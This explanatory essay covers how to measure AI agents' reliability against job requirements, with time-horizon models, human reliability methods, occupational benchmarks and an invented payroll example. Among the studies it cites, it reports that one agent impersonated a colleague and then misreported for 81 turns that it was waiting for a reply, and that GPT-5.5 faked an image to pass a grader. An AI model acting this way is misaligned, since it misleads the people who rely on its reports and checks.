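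With 100 issues in each group, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the 25-point difference between people and the agent in case B would be clear, but a 10-point difference would not. The agent can attempt an issue twice because its memory can be wiped in between, but a person would remember the first attempt, so each issue needs two outsiders. At two hours per attempt and METR's price of $143.61 an hour, their work would cost about $57,000. The maintainers would also spend 100 hours reviewing 400 solutions, at 15 minutes each.

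Case C would not show whether the missing knowledge can be learned only by doing the work. To find out, the project could keep the outsiders and the agent on for a month, let the maintainers correct both in the usual way, and let the agent keep notes. Then both would attempt a new set of issues. If only the outsiders had improved, the agent's weakness would be learning on the job, which neither a longer briefing nor a test of isolated tasks would reveal.

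## How often an agent must succeed

If a project's maintainers accept 80% of an agent's solutions, they still have to catch the other 20%. Whether that success rate is high enough depends on how much harm a bad solution does them and how easily they can spot it. An evaluator usually has to pick a success rate without knowing either. METR uses 50% for its headline figure mainly because it can measure that rate best.

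### Why 50% is convenient

Oxford researcher Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that 50% is the easiest success level to estimate robustly. METR's logistic curve is steepest in the middle, so a small error in the success rate there hardly changes the estimated task length. If the fitted curve for the earlier example of an agent with a two-hour horizon were half a percentage point too high, correcting it would shorten the 50% horizon by about two minutes but halve the 99% horizon, from 76 seconds to 38.

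A 50% success rate is enough for some work. A mathematician with a proof checker, for example, can reject an agent's wrong proofs with almost no effort. But a store clerk who sent half the customers to the wrong floor would soon lose the job, and METR says some work requires a success rate of 98% or more.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon mainly because it would need about 300 tasks in each band of human time. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 different tasks in a row only about 5% of the time, so a clean record on that many tasks is fairly good evidence of a failure rate below 1%. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people reliably. It expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at almost the same rate. Even if that guess is correct, it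 doesn't show how long the 99% horizon is today.

### Ord's half-life

Ord proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then:

S(t) = exp(−kt)

The number k is the *hazard*, the rate at which an agent that has not yet failed fails. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with the half-life corresponding to the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Letting the agent keep working therefore does not turn a one-day horizon into a two-day horizon.

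For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the most METR's suite could measure reliably in May 2026, k is 0.693 / 16, or about 0.043 per hour. Solving the formula for t gives:

80% horizon = −ln(0.8) / 0.043 = 5.2 hours

99% horizon = −ln(0.99) / 0.043 = 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes

In this model, the 99% horizon is always about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models released since 2023, the delay would be a little over two years.

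A constant hazard makes sense if a task is a series of small steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake. Ord found that the formula fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. But it predicts longer 80% horizons than the logistic fit gives:

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant hazard | 80% horizon from the logistic fit |
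|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 4 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes |

The GPT-5 figures are METR's from August 2025, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The Opus 4.6 figures come from a curve that Zhao (2026) fitted to METR's data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The first gap is within the margin of error, but the third is more than threefold.

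In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^a)

Here s sets the overall length of task the agent can manage, and a sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if a is 1, falls if a is below 1, and rises if a is above 1. The value of a was below 1 for every agent and near 0.6 for most. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. It therefore does better than the first model predicted on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

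The choice of formula makes a great difference to an employer who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

| Required success | Constant hazard | Logistic curve (b = 0.7) | Weibull curve (a = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 seconds |

Ord found an even larger gap in his own comparison, where the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve was a twentieth of the logistic figure. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better and Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible, but the data are not enough to show which is right. An employer who needs a 99% success rate therefore cannot get a usable number from either curve.

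The logistic curve also fits very easy tasks poorly. It predicts near-certain success on them, but agents still occasionally fail one, and a single such failure counts so heavily against the fit that the whole curve flattens. In Barry's March note, METR (2026) tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better.

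### One curve, two explanations

Ord inferred a change within tasks from a curve that compares different tasks. Zhao shows that such a curve cannot justify this inference, however precisely METR measures it.

Success can fall off slowly with task length for two reasons. The agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because the riskiest decisions come early. Or the hazard, meaning the risk of failure at any given moment, may be constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others. The agent then fails nearly all the long hard tasks, and its remaining successes come from the easy ones, where the hazard is much lower. Ord raised this second possibility in a footnote in 2025.

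For example, suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour for agent A, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. Agent A completes 50% of the hard one-hour tasks and 92% of the easy ones, or 71% overall. Agent B finds all tasks of the same length equally hard, but its hazard falls as it works, at just the rate that makes it match agent A's average at every length. If each agent attempts each task once, their curves are identical. Running every task twice separates them:

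| Human time | Success in one run, both agents | Agent A succeeds twice | Agent B succeeds twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 55% | 38% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 25% | 15% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 13% | 6% |

Agent A's hazard is constant, so it is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. Agent B is less likely to succeed at the two one-hour runs than at the single two-hour task, because its hazard is higher early in a task and each run starts it over. An agent whose hazard rose during a task would be more likely to succeed at the two shorter runs.

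Zhao's test measures how many times task length must double for the single-run success rate to fall to the rate at which two runs both succeed. Exactly one doubling points to a constant hazard, more than one to a falling hazard, and less than one to a rising hazard.

In METR's public records, no model's 95% interval lay entirely above one doubling, so Zhao found no evidence that an agent's risk of failing at any given moment falls during a task. For the five strongest models on METR's original tasks, including o3 and GPT-5, the intervals lay entirely below one doubling, with an estimate of about 0.3 for GPT-5. Taken at face value, these results mean that the risk rises as those agents work, as it would if early mistakes piled up.

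That second result is fragile. On METR's revised tasks, it held for nine of the ten strongest models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none of them when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. Runs launched together can fail together because of a server fault, which would look like a rising hazard, so Zhao repeated the test on pairs of runs launched at different times. The result still held for all five models on the original tasks, but for only three of the five models that could be tested this way on the revised tasks.

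The hardest assumption to defend is that the first hour of an eight-hour task resembles a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder per minute, agents could produce the same pattern without accumulating mistakes. METR's data cannot rule this out, because each task appears at only one length. An evaluator could test the assumption by creating versions of a long task that end after one hour, two hours, four hours and so on, and running each version several times.

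### Half the tasks or half the time

Differences in an agent's success rate from task to task matter to employers, regardless of how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. Employers may need to treat two agents with the same 50% success rate in opposite ways if one always fails the same half of its tasks and the other fails half its attempts at every task.

| What the employer does | Agent that fails the same half of its tasks | Agent that fails every task half the time |
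|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first attempt | 50% succeed | 50% succeed |
| Allows three attempts and keeps one that passes a reliable check | 50% succeed | 88% succeed |
| Delegates only tasks that the agent has done before | 100% succeed, on half the work | 50% succeed |

Retrying helps only the second agent, and sorting tasks helps only the first.

Real agents fall between these two cases. In METR's 2025 runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, giving it three attempts at each task, with a reliable way to check the results, would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only about 63%. If an employer could identify the tasks it always solved in advance and assign it only those, the agent would look almost perfectly reliable on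 work of around two hours, even though its official 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's agents, not just GPT-5. Repeated runs all succeeded or all failed far more often than chance would predict. Zhao also cites a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. The logistic curve with b = 0.7 would make it about five times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent.

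Finding the safe third is harder than these figures suggest. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six of METR's runs more than half the time. Six passes out of six are consistent with a success rate as low as 61%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Employers also seldom have exactly the same task twice, so they have to sort work by features they can see beforehand, such as an invoice's format or the part of the code that needs a repair, and then check whether those features predict success. Broad categories are unlikely to be enough. Monitoring training runs was among the kinds of work agents did best at OpenAI, but they still failed to finish about a fifth of it alone.

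A new model may also fail on different tasks from the old one, so an employer would have to repeat the sorting after an upgrade even if the average success rate had gone up.

### Critical incidents

Industries in which mistakes can kill people have long had to decide how reliable each part of a job must be. One method they use is the *critical incident technique*, which the psychologist John Flanagan developed in the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War and described in a 1954 article. Instructors had attributed trainee pilots' failures to causes such as a lack of inherent flying ability. These explanations did not help anyone select or train the next group, so Flanagan wanted accounts of what people had done.

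The analyst first agrees with experts on the aim of the activity. Observers then describe incidents in which someone's behaviour clearly helped or hindered that aim, including what led up to the behaviour and what resulted from it. The analyst sorts the incidents into types of behaviour and keeps collecting until new ones add almost nothing. Flanagan's rule of thumb was to stop when another 100 incidents produced only two or three new types. Reaching that point could take 1,000 to 2,000 incidents for a skilled job.

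In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 accounts of pilots' mistakes with cockpit controls. In about half, the pilot had confused one control with another, for example by moving the landing-gear lever instead of the flap lever. A list of pilots' tasks with the time spent on each would not show this problem. Moving a lever takes a second or two, so an evaluator who sampled a pilot's work by time might never test it.

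Klein's critical decision method grew out of Flanagan's critical incident technique. Klein's interviewers study an expert's reasoning in one hard case, while Flanagan's analysts collect enough cases to show which behaviour determines success or failure. Agent software records every action, so much of the data already exists for agents.

**Criticality ratings** are an easier way to identify the tasks where mistakes matter most. Analysts add a question to the task inventory about how serious the consequences would be if a worker did the task wrong. O\*NET asks workers a similar question about their whole occupation, on a five-point scale from "not serious at all" to "extremely serious". An evaluator who wanted different success thresholds for different tasks would need a rating for each task.

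Money makes the link between criticality and reliability easy to see. If an employer will accept a certain average loss each time someone does a task, the required success rate is:

required success = 1 − acceptable loss / cost of a failure

Suppose the department store will accept an average loss of 10 cents per task. Sending a customer to the wrong floor costs it perhaps 50 cents in goodwill, so an agent at the information desk needs to get directions right at least 80% of the time. If each mistake with a cheque costs $200, the agent needs to get cheques right at least 99.95% of the time. Both tasks take a minute or two, yet an agent could easily be ready for one and nowhere near ready for the other. A single threshold for the whole job would be too strict for the directions or much too lax for the cheques.

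The ratings are the weak point because workers often have to guess at the consequences, and a five-point scale cannot distinguish a loss of $200 from one of $200,000 if raters call both serious. A file of critical incidents would give them real cases to judge from.

### Error, dependence and recovery

*Human reliability analysis* estimates how likely people are to make a particular mistake and leave it uncorrected. Engineers use it mostly for nuclear power stations and other hazardous plants. The classic method is in a 1983 handbook that Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst divides a procedure into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress and poor equipment.

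The basic probability of choosing the wrong switch from a row of similar, clearly labeled ones is 0.003. A colleague who checks the step against a written list misses about one error in ten, so the chance of an uncorrected error is 0.003 × 0.1, or three in 10,000. METR's data include no comparable rate for missed errors because METR scores only the finished work. An agent that made twenty mistakes and repaired them all would pass, just like an agent that made none.

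Analysts also have to allow for *dependence*, where one failure makes another more likely. A tired operator who skips a step may skip the next one too, and a checker who trusts the operator may not look closely. The handbook defines five levels of dependence. If the second action has probability N of failing on its own, its probability of failing after the first has failed is N with no dependence, (1 + N)/2 with high dependence, and 1 with complete dependence.

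The same sums apply to an employer who has one agent check another's work. Suppose the first agent makes a mistake in 10 tasks out of 100, and the second, considered alone, would miss 10% of mistakes:

| Dependence | Chance that the second agent misses a mistake | Mistakes left in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0 |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5 |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3 |
| High | 55% | 5.5 |
| Complete | 100% | 10.0 |

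Two copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, then after one failed run, a second run on the same task would fail five times out of six. The handbook's formula for high dependence gives only three times out of four. Checking is often easier than doing, so a copy might still catch mistakes it would have made itself. But if each copy has a 10% failure rate, mistakes would probably get past both in more than the one task in 100 that an employer would expect from multiplying the two rates.

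*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how agents recover from their own mistakes. The researchers had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. The first serious error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents later received evidence that contradicted the error, and in 88% of those cases none of them acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

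In one run from another data set, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Returning to a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough to correct the error in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the error was in the plan or a general rule the agents were following, so they would probably have repeated it. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend independent judges that look specifically for the evidence the agents ignored.

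These figures cover only failed runs, so they leave out any run in which an agent noticed its mistake, fixed it and finished. They therefore can't give a recovery rate. Flanagan collected successes as well as failures for this reason. To measure the recovery rate, an evaluator would plant the same error in many runs and count the runs in which the agent got past it.

### What people achieve on the same tasks

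METR's human baseliners fell far short of the 99% success rate that might be expected of a competent worker. Only 51% of their attempts on the two longer suites succeeded. Ord estimates from METR's chart that their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, it should have dropped to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

People may therefore be better than agents at recovering from mistakes during long work, but the chart does not show this because it combines people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the weaker ones would tend to fail early and the stronger ones would keep the average success rate up on long tasks, as easy tasks did for agent A.

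According to METR, baseliners also failed for reasons unrelated to their skill, and such failures distort the estimates at short lengths. The analysis that changed Ord's mind gave people a Weibull value of 0.37, well below the agents' 0.6. Combined with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, that would mean people reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. Programmers are more dependable than that. The error comes from extrapolating a curve fitted to difficult tasks, which some people abandoned, to a success rate for which there is almost no data. The agents' 99% horizons are extrapolated in the same way.

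There is better evidence for trivial tasks. METR's March note cites research on human reliability that puts people's failure rate between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, and one of the note's alternative curves assumes that agents' success rate can't exceed 99.5% either. Under that assumption, an agent has a 99% horizon but no 99.9% horizon, because its success rate would be below 99.9% on tasks of any length. At the cited failure rates, a person working alone would have no 99.9% horizon either.

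The 51% success rate of METR's human baseliners understates how reliable the same people would be in a job, because employers arrange work so that somebody catches the mistakes. A programmer who fails half of METR's 90-minute tasks would have colleagues to ask for help at work and a reviewer to send back incorrect code, neither of which METR's tasks include.

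## Building a benchmark that represents an occupation

An agent could pass every one of METR's tasks without answering a customer's complaint or filing a tax return. High scores on them are weak evidence that an agent can do a job made up of such work, however reliable it is. The three views of measurement therefore also differ on content validity, which is whether a test's tasks fairly represent the work. Employers face the same problem with hiring tests and usually address it through content validation.

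### Content validation

Once an employer has written a hiring test from a job analysis, content validation means asking people who know the work whether each item belongs. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to count their answers. Each expert marks an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The item's content validity ratio is:

ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

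N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the item essential. If 9 out of 10 experts call it essential, the ratio is (9 − 5)/5, or 0.8. The ratio is 1 if they all do, 0 if exactly half do, and negative if fewer than half do.

Small panels can agree by chance. If ten experts chose by coin toss, eight or more would choose "essential" 5.5% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time. An analyst who wants to keep the risk of chance agreement below 5% needs at least nine of the ten votes.

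The ratio covers only items already written, so it would not show that a test for the information clerk left out customers. The analyst also has to compare the whole test with the task inventory and ask the panel what is missing.

The Uniform Guidelines set two further limits on content validation that also suit AI benchmarks. They accepted it for samples of work, but not for tests of broad traits such as intelligence or judgement, or of knowledge that employees would learn on the job. By the same reasoning, a set of payroll tasks can support a claim about payroll but not one about "reasoning", and an agent should not fail because it has never seen the company's own forms.

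### Three ways to sample work

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) from the top down, starting with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, it picked occupations with the highest total wages whose work is at least 60% digital, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work they had done into 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. Each task has a request, usually some files, and the product the professional made. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and reports its results on those.

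*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) built its benchmark from work that freelancers had already sold. The team collected 550 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240. The projects include architecture, animation, data analysis and product design. The team excluded physical work, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

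Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew the broadest sample in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had GPT-4 review nearly all of O\*NET's task statements and kept the tasks on which it estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned the statements into scenarios of about 150 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that a scenario was realistic and rated five AI models' answers to it. The survey is meant to cover 11,536 tasks. The first wave, which ran until July 2026, covers 6,648 of them, with 60,845 ratings of 41 models.

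None of these samples would fully satisfy a job analyst. GDPval's experts rated its published tasks 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but they judged each task individually. Together, the tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for these occupations, an average of fewer than five out of 33 per occupation. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, or only about two per occupation.

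The Remote Labor Index matches the length of real Upwork jobs well, with a median of 11.5 hours, but it leaves out working with a client, which most freelancers do every week. Mertens and colleagues cover far more of the economy than the other two, but with at most two scenarios per task. Their models could only write text, up to 700 words, so the survey cannot show whether an agent could open the right file or update a record.

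Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the benchmarks GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect scores on all three to rise along with practical usefulness. But the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a very high score would not mean AI could automate a digital profession from end to end.

### Graders and results

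All three tests rely on human judgement, but their graders apply different standards. In GDPval, experts from the occupation compare an agent's product with a professional's without being told which is which, and a comparison takes more than an hour. The blinding is imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Mertens and colleagues had one worker rate each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 means a manager could use it without edits.

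| Test | Median human time | Models | Work that met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 5 hours | Claude Opus 4.1, the best at launch in 2025 | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours | Claude Fable 5, the best in July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2.75 hours | All 41, released from 2023 to August 2025 | 60% |

These percentages depend at least as much on the test as on the model. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against professionals on GDPval, but it scored 1.7% on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Both benchmarks compare it with experienced people, but RLI's freelance projects are longer and often require video, audio or three-dimensional models, which agents in 2025 handled badly. A developer could therefore make GPT-5 look nearly ready for professional work or nearly useless by choosing which work to sample.

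Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise comes from a better set-up. The newer agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, a second agent to criticise their work and a budget of $50 to $150 per project, up from $30. The best score also represents only about 38 completed projects, so its margin of error is nearly five percentage points.

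Agreement rates between graders are hard to compare across benchmarks. Two GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement for the Remote Labor Index. But graders often agree by chance when almost every verdict is "fail". Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95.1% of the time, so the 94.4% figure is weak evidence of good judgement.

Work that loses to a professional's can also still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GDPval tasks GPT-5 had lost, and these experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of the losses bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the losses, they preferred GPT-5's version. Catastrophic failures would then make up close to 2% of all GPT-5's work, and for some occupations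 that figure matters more than the win rate.

GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but checking its work and redoing what falls short uses up most of the time saved. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a result, compared with 404 minutes to do the task. If the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough, the time saved is about 11%.

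### Task length outside software

In the tests drawn from occupations, success does not fall as steeply as in METR's data when tasks take humans longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to METR's data and their own, and both percentage-point figures below start from a 60% success rate.

| Test | What happens to success as human time rises |
|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Falls about 26 points for a tenfold rise |
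| Mertens and colleagues | Falls about 6.6 points for a tenfold rise |
| GDPval | Highest on tasks under two hours, then falls steadily |
| Remote Labor Index | Stays flat or rises slightly |

Poor estimates of human time could flatten a curve, and the last three tests all used estimates rather than measured times. For GDPval's published tasks, the median estimate is 5 hours in the original paper and 2.34 hours in *Joules-to-GDP*, and the original paper gives the average as 6.7 hours in one place and 9.5 in another. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical time in their survey would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope as steep as METR's. Most of the expert estimates METR examined were within a factor of four.

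Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work is a more likely explanation for the difference, since METR's software tasks tend to have one right outcome and most office work doesn't. But in their own results, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations is almost the same as the slope for all occupations together, so moving from software to other work cannot explain the whole difference.

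How the work is graded probably matters too. METR uses programs that run the finished work and fail it if it breaks. A worker reading a 700-word answer may miss a mistake, and longer tasks leave more room for mistakes. The scenarios may also be cut-down versions of the longest tasks. A tenth of the ratings are for tasks said to take a person 25 hours or more, yet the brief fits in a paragraph and the answer on two pages. Some workers may have reported how long the real task takes them rather than the cut-down version.

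In the Remote Labor Index, project length is confounded with project type. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly but current models cannot do, while models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The center decided not to report time horizons for the benchmark because the curve relating success to project length fits the data so poorly.

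A horizon is almost meaningless when the curve of success rate against task length is flat. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all 41 models, the 50% horizon would be about 100 hours and the 80% horizon under three seconds. Raising success from 60% to 62% would double either one. Mertens and colleagues report that horizons doubled every 2.7 months but prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself. For the best models on tasks of an hour and a half, the success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

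This also affects how to read the very different horizons METR found for different kinds of work. An earlier draft by Mertens and colleagues gives the doubling times in that comparison as two to six months, with some exceptions. METR did not report the shape of the curve for each kind of work, so some of the horizons may come from steep curves and others from nearly flat ones.

Mertens and colleagues studied 22 job families and found that success fell clearly as tasks got longer in only half of them. An occupation usually mixes several kinds of work, so its benchmark should report success separately for each duty. A time horizon is still useful within a duty if the tasks are similar and success falls as they get longer.

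### Stating what a score covers

A reader also needs to know what the agent had to do to earn its score. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers define the work activity, describe the setting and score the product that the next person would receive.

Hua and colleagues chose the activity as the unit because the usual labels are too broad or too narrow. A "healthcare" benchmark might test advising patients or updating their records, and a good score for summarising documents does not show that an agent can investigate a fraud. From 12,464 O\*NET task statements, they derived 18 activities that recur across occupations: analysis, administration, design, inspection, troubleshooting, record-keeping, teaching, carrying out procedures, representing a client or organisation, coordination, creative production, fabrication, appraisal,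 advising, investigation, emergency response, self-study and rule enforcement.

The setting has four parts. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to a payroll clerk.

| Part of the setting | What the developer should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Which documents the agent gets, and whether some are irrelevant, outdated or contradictory | Two versions of the overtime policy, one of them expired |
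| Tools | What the agent can search, edit or send, and whether changes last from one step to the next | It can edit the payroll system but not the bank's |
| Role and scope | What the agent may decide and what it must pass to someone else | It may correct hours but not approve a bonus |
| Workflow state | Where the work stands at the start and what should exist at the end | The manager has approved the hours, and the agent leaves a draft pay run for review |

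A work task often has to produce more than a correct answer. If an agent changes somebody's pay, the next clerk needs the new amount, the reason for the change and the document that supports it. A grader who checks only the amount would pass work that a colleague could not use.

Hua and colleagues apply this to one GDPval task, in which a federal grants manager must create a tool for assessing the risk of funding an applicant. They classify the task as inspection and design, with a little record-keeping. A good result shows that the model can produce a compliance document from a detailed brief, but not that it can administer grants, because nobody used the tool to review an application, and no approval or filing followed.

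The guidance would make exaggerated claims easier to spot, but it deals mainly with reporting. Hua and colleagues' three steps don't cover how to sample tasks, so a developer could follow all the guidance and accurately describe a test that doesn't represent the occupation.

### A worked illustration: the payroll clerk

A benchmark for payroll clerks shows how the pieces could fit together. All the numbers in this illustration are invented.

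The builder starts with an inventory of 40 tasks in five duties. Fifty clerks at different employers estimate the share of time each duty takes, and their supervisors rate its criticality from 1 to 5. The builder can afford 120 test tasks and divides them in proportion to time multiplied by criticality:

| Duty | Share of time | Criticality | Time × criticality | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
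| Collect and check hours | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 24 |
| Calculate and issue pay | 20% | 4 | 0.8 | 32 |
| Answer employees' questions | 25% | 2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Handle leavers, back pay and court-ordered deductions | 15% | 4 | 0.6 | 24 |
| Report and pay taxes | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 20 |

If the builder allocated tasks by time alone, taxes would get only 12. Multiplying by the rating treats a 4 as twice as serious as a 2, which a rating scale cannot justify, so the builder uses this method only to decide how many tasks to write. To estimate the agent's share of the job, the builder weights the results by time.

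Ten payroll supervisors then judge the draft tasks. The builder keeps the tasks that at least nine of them call essential and asks the panel what the set leaves out. The supervisors might point out that in every draft, the manager approves the hours on time.

Half of the tasks form 12 chains, each with one task from every duty. In one chain, an employee leaves in the middle of the month and still owes the company for a travel pass. The agent has to get the final hours from a manager who replies a day later, work out the deduction, issue the pay, report the tax and answer the employee's complaint about the amount. The agent attempts each chain both with its own earlier results, including any mistakes, and with correct inputs supplied at the start of every task. The difference in performance shows how much its earlier mistakes harm its later work.

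For each simulated employer, the builder prepares a *context pack* with pay policies, three months of records, old emails and notes from interviews with experienced clerks about hard cases. The pack contains what a clerk would have, without pointers to the right page. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length by removing such pointers, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context. Hong and colleagues also made models gather their own context in the tests at Epoch AI.

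Payroll clerks with at least five years' experience provide the human baseline. They spend two days with the context pack, because an employer would give a new clerk at least that long, and then do the tasks while being timed. The agent attempts every task six times. Graders see the work of clerks and agents mixed together, without names.

The benchmark then reports each duty separately, next to the success rate that an employer would need:

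| Duty | Needed | Clerks | Agent | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and check hours | 90% | 96% | 94% | The agent does it, with spot checks |
| Calculate and issue pay | 99% | 98% | 97% | The agent drafts and a clerk reviews |
| Answer employees' questions | 85% | 93% | 88% | The agent does it, with spot checks |
| Handle leavers, back pay and deductions | 98% | 90% | 61% | A clerk does it |
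| Report and pay taxes | 99% | 99% | 95% | The agent drafts and a clerk reviews |

The agent's overall score, weighted by time, is 88%, but it meets the standard only in duties that take up 55% of a clerk's time. Someone has to review or do the rest. An employer who saw only the overall score might expect to need a clerk for just an eighth of the work. Like the agent, the clerks miss the standard for pay and for leavers, which is why payroll departments have a second person check both.

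The agent does worse on the chains. Across 72 attempts, it completes all five tasks 33 times when it gets correct inputs and 25 times when it has to use its own earlier results. Even with correct inputs, it succeeds in under half of the attempts, mostly because every chain contains one of the difficult cases.

The test is better at ruling an agent out than at clearing it. The 94% for checking hours is based on only 24 tasks, so its margin of error is about ten points. An agent that passed all 20 tax tasks could still have a failure rate of 14%. An employer who needs 99% would have to keep reviewing the agent's tax work and count its mistakes over several hundred real cases.

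### Cost, privacy, leaks and changing jobs

Expert grading is expensive. GDPval uses nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison takes over an hour, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of experts' time. The payroll benchmark would cost less because a program can check amounts of pay and tax. People would mainly grade the answers to employees and the difficult cases, a total of 264 pieces of work per agent. If three graders each spent ten minutes on every piece, this would take 132 hours, not counting any grading of the chains. An industry association could afford that for each major model, but a small employer could not.

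Automated graders are cheaper than human ones, but they can overestimate how often new agents succeed. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one until it matched human verdicts on older models, then tried it on two new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. A grader has to open that model to notice this, and agents still operate 3D modeling software poorly. However, the automated grader ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. A benchmark builder could therefore use one to compare agents, provided that people grade a sample of each new agent's work to calibrate the pass rate.

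Privacy is a harder problem for payroll than for most work, since real records contain names, salaries and court orders. Mazeika and colleagues replaced personal details with invented ones, and GDPval leaves out tasks that need personal information. Invented records are safe to share but tend to be too tidy, because the people who invent them don't think of the odd mistakes found in real ones. An employer could instead run the test on its own records inside its own systems and publish only the results, but outsiders would then have to trust the employer's account.

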